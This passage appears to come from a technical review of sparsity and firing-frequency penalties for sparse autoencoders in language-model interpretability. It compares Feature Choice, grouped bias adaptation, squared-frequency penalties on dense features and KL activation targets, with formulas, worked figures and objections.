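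Both methods also reconstructed better than TopK at the same sparsity. During the Mutual Choice stage, an extra error term trains "dying" features to reconstruct what the other features missed. Ayonrinde calls a feature "dying" if it is among the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for its rank.

Feature Choice had no dead features at any size. With about 6,000 features, TopK also had none, while 9% died in a standard L1 autoencoder. For larger dictionaries, Ayonrinde compares Feature Choice's 0% with 7% for TopK at 16 million features and 65% for L1 at 34 million. The TopK and L1 figures come from other groups' autoencoders, trained on much larger language models, so they aren't directly comparable with the Feature Choice result.

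A count of zero dead features also means less when the rule itself forces features to fire. If a feature must keep two tokens from every batch, it keeps the two best matches even when neither contains what the feature represents. In a batch of 1,536 tokens, the lowest nonzero frequency is one token per batch, or 0.065%, which is 65 times too high for a feature that should fire on one token in 100,000. Ayonrinde therefore advises using batches large enough that each feature is expected to fire every few batches.

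### A different target for each group of features

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) present the closest modern counterpart to the target penalty. They set target firing frequencies but use no sparsity penalty. They argue that a uniform target could suppress rare features or overwhelm common ones, so they divide the features into equal groups and halve the target from each group to the next. With ten groups and a first target of 0.1, the next two targets are 0.05 and 0.025, and the last is about 0.0002.

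Ordinary gradient descent trains all the weights except the features' biases, using the reconstruction error alone. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the biases:

1. Measure each feature's firing frequency since the last adjustment, and its largest weighted input.
2. If the frequency is above the group's target, lower the feature's bias by a small fraction of that largest input.
3. If the frequency is below one in a million, raise the bias by a small fraction of the group's average largest input.
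4. Otherwise, leave the bias alone.

The target is a maximum firing rate. A feature with a target of 0.1 can fire on one token in 10,000 without being pushed to fire more often, whereas a KL penalty would push it strongly to do so. The rule counts firings instead of averaging activations, so rescaling a feature's activations doesn't help it meet the target, and no penalty shrinks them.

The lower limit mainly catches features that didn't fire at all. With batches of 4,096 tokens, 50 steps cover 204,800 tokens, and a single firing among them gives a frequency of about five in a million. A feature with a true frequency of 0.00001 would have a 13% chance of not firing in that many tokens and getting an unnecessary push.

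The targets don't determine L0. With 32,768 features in ten groups, L0 would be about 655 if every feature fired at its maximum rate, but most can fire much less often. A user who needs a particular L0 would still have to adjust the groups or their targets.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and learned more consistent features when training started from different random weights. L1 was also consistent but reconstructed worse. They also prove that bias adaptation finds all the true features when the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures that meet certain conditions. They call the method free of tuning, but it still requires setting the groups, their targets, two step sizes and the lower limit, which they claim are easy to choose.

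### An extra price for dense features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to remove dense features without setting targets for the others. Because an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 research update, add a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. If pⱼ is the frequency of feature j in the batch, the penalty has the form

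λ Σⱼ (pⱼ + pⱼ²/f).

The first term is the usual JumpReLU penalty on L0. The constant f is the frequency at which the second term equals the first. The penalty increases with a feature's frequency pⱼ at the rate λ(1 + 2pⱼ/f). The table compares this rate with the KL penalty's for on/off features, with λ = β = 1, f = 0.1 and a KL target of 0.01.

| Firing frequency | L0 penalty | With the squared term | KL target |
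|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1.0002 | −999 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.02 | −9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

The penalty per firing is never negative, so it never pushes a rare feature to fire more often. For features that fire on less than 1% of tokens, the penalty is almost the same as the ordinary L0 penalty. In the one-feature case, where the best JumpReLU threshold is the square root of the penalty per firing, λ = ¼ gives a threshold of 0.5 for a rare feature and about 1.7 for one that fires on half of all tokens.

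This penalty also works with small batches. Random variation in a batch of 4,096 tokens raises the average penalty on a rare feature by only about 0.2%, because the squared term is small at low frequencies.

Smith and colleagues considered using the squared term alone, which would have avoided the extra setting f. With that term alone, the rate at a frequency of 0.01 is 1,000 times the rate at 0.00001, so the autoencoder can lower its penalty by shifting activity from common features to rare ones. For a given L0, the sum of squares is lowest when all the frequencies are equal. Frequencies therefore cluster narrowly around the average, with few common or rare features, much as they would with a single target. The linear term prevents most of this by applying nearly the full rate to even the rarest features.

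In sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the combined penalty removed most high-frequency features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with that of TopK and Gated autoencoders.

Interpretability was again scored by how well a language model's description of a feature predicts the feature's activity. The average scores showed no clear pattern when every feature counted equally. With features weighted by how often they fire, the new penalty tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU, although Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0.

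Smith and colleagues prefer the weighted average because it reflects what a researcher sees on a typical token. In their example, almost every feature in an autoencoder detects one particular pair of words, while a few dense features do all the reconstruction. The unweighted score would be excellent, but the dense features could be impossible to interpret.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues combined a similar penalty with a target for L0. An aggressive version removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The L0 target sets the total activity, and the penalty discourages any one feature from firing too often, but the frequencies otherwise depend on the data. McDougall and colleagues found that more frequent features were slightly less interpretable, whereas the radiology study found no such relationship.

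Anthropic's January 2025 method, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, revives dead features without setting a target firing frequency. On every sample, it adds a small penalty for each feature whose input is below its firing threshold, in proportion to the shortfall. This penalty pushes a feature that fires on 1% of tokens upward almost as strongly as one that never fires.

### Objections to removing dense features

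A low frequency is easy to achieve without making the features any better. Suppose a feature that fires on 40% of tokens is replaced by eight features that each fire on a different eighth of those tokens. L0 doesn't change, but with f = 0.1 the penalty falls from 2λ to 0.6λ. If the eight features are as hard to interpret as the original, the problem remains but no longer shows up in the frequency distribution. Smith and colleagues mention this possibility but don't rule it out.

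The frequency penalty is also large for the pairs of dense features with opposite directions that Sun and colleagues found. When each member of a pair fires on half of all tokens, an ordinary L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for the pair, but the frequency penalty adds 6λ.

A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, objects more generally that dense features might be the axes of a space the language model uses all the time. Splitting them up would then take the autoencoder further from the model. The commenter also calls the penalty ad hoc, because the usual sparsity penalty relates to how briefly one can describe the activations, but there is no comparable reason to care about the spread of frequencies.

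A team member replied that an ad hoc training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what matters. The commenter agreed in principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores do this. That doubt seems justified, because a real feature that tracks the model's uncertainty could score badly. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense features is a good goal, and they had not tested the new autoencoders on practical tasks.

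### Average-activation targets in recent work

KL targets seem very rare in recent interpretability work. The closest example for language is *SPINE* (2017), which trained an autoencoder on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) with a target for each unit's average activation. It added a second sparsity penalty because the penalty for missing this target can fall to zero without a sparse code. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) applied the method to medical vocabulary and lists three weights to tune, one for the reconstruction error and one for each penalty.

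The standard KL penalty is still used outside interpretability. *Reducción de ruido por medio de autoencoders* (2025) combines it with a penalty on squared weights to remove noise from the gravitational-wave signal GW150914. Because the goal is a clean signal, it matters less whether individual features have a meaning or how many are active.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses a KL penalty on masks that show which parts of an image a classifier needs. It rejects L1 because a network can reduce an L1 penalty by dimming the whole mask, just as an autoencoder can by shrinking its activations. The KL penalty's target is a Beta distribution, as in Rippel and Adams's method, but it applies to the mask rather than to autoencoder features.

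Researchers studying biological models have mostly borrowed methods from language-model work rather than using targets. *SAE-RNA* (2025) uses L1 with λ = 0.003 on a model of RNA sequences. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses TopK on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. With k = 32 and 4,608 features, the average firing frequency is 0.7%, but individual features can fire more or less often. The number of dead features ranged from 0 in the first layer to 70 in one of the last.

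*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) penalises per-feature sparsity without any target. For each feature, it takes the list of activations z over n samples, subtracts a learned constant b, and computes

(‖z − b‖₁/‖z − b‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖·‖₂ is the length of the list. The result is 0 if only one entry is non-zero and 1 if all entries are equal in size. Rescaling a feature doesn't change it, and the learned constant absorbs any fixed offset, so neither of the tricks that defeat an average-activation target works here.

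For an on/off feature with b = 0 and many samples, this measure is close to √p, where p is the firing frequency. Its slope is 1/(2√p), which is 5 at a frequency of 1% and 50 at 0.01%. The downward push is therefore stronger for rarer features, whereas a KL penalty pushes up any feature that fires less often than its target.
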